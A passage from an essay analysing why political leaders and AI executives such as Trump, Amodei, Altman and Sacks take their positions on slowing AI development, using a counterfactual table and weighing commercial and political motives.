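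This test is also weak because everyone heard about the hacks, which leaves no comparison group. At about the same time, Alberto notes, there was also a safety warning from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, and a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. Both may have made powerful AI seem closer. The AI Policy Institute and Pew did their June polling before the Hugging Face attack, so those polls can't show whether it changed public opinion.

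### Would they change their conclusion?

We can also find out what a position depends on by imagining one fact changed at a time. The answers below are judgements based on what each person has said and done. Bessent is left out because he takes no position in the statements above on slowing AI.

| | If misalignment were likelier | If the rival were a democracy | If another party governed at home | If people could check compliance |
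|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Unclear | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| Johnson | Unclear | Perhaps | Unclear | Perhaps |
| Sacks | For companies, not for rules | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |
| Huang | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Altman | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Amodei has already changed his conclusion because he came to see misalignment as more likely. Greater danger would matter to Sacks too, but he would let the companies decide whether to slow down. Trump and Huang reject the premise that misalignment is more likely, so it is impossible to tell whether accepting it would change their positions.

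Amodei's plan treats democracies and authoritarian states differently. If China were a democracy, he would have little reason to limit the slowdown to what the American lead allows. Trump talks more about winning than about the rival's form of government, and his 2025 AI strategy calls for global dominance, which would mean dominance over France as much as over China. The public seems closer to Amodei. Americans' trust in the European Union to regulate AI is only one point below their trust in their own country, while their trust in China is 31 points below.

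Trump wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". That reassurance depends entirely on who is president, and he probably wouldn't accept it from a Democrat. Pew's party gap suggests that many voters would also change their minds about the government if another party were in power.

Distrust of China would probably persist if another party took power. Transformer describes how policymakers under President Biden came to see slowing China's AI as essential, and Trump has kept many of the resulting chip controls. Amodei's wish for an American lead also seems to depend little on who is in power, since he still wanted one after the Trump administration tried to cut his company off from all federal business.

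Amodei would support an ambitious agreement with China only if people could check compliance. Kumari explains that Amodei wants either strong verification or limits so modest that neither side could gain an existential military advantage by cheating. Johnson says he objects to a moratorium because America would lose its edge, but a mutual halt with good inspections might avoid that. Senator Rounds and Jason Matheny raised similar objections to the 2023 pause. Inspections would do less to persuade Trump, who rejects all global regulation, or Sacks, whose complaint about protecting established companies doesn't depend on whether China cheats.

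Amodei's position therefore depends on both his beliefs about AI risk and trust, and he has explained fairly clearly how. Trump dismisses AI risk as a hoax, and his position depends on trust in himself and a wish to win.

### Could money and politics explain it instead?

The simplest rival explanation is that people support whatever suits their business. That would explain Huang's opposition to a slowdown. It could also apply to Amodei and Altman, who run the two leading laboratories, because rules could protect them from newer competitors. Sacks added that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump instead attacked them for acting against their own interests, asking when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Depending on its terms, a slowdown could benefit their companies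 or ruin them, but it is unlikely to do both.

Neither theory easily explains Musk's reaction. He indicated that he agreed with Amodei, although his company xAI trails the leaders and would gain nothing from a freeze that kept companies in their current order. He might still benefit if pacing slowed the leaders more than it slowed him. Commercial interest can explain almost any position, so it is little help in judging which reasons are sincere. Alberto mentions a suspicion that Amodei's essay was marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public, but he thinks Amodei is mostly honest, because Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had any power to impose it.

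Politicians and executives also have reasons to say things they don't quite believe. Trump made his remarks days before a summit with Xi Jinping, when admitting worry about American AI might have weakened his negotiating position. Amodei needed the support of a government that cares a great deal about beating China, so he had a reason to sound tough on Beijing whatever he thought privately. When Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, Altman appealed to his ambition instead, replying, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho".
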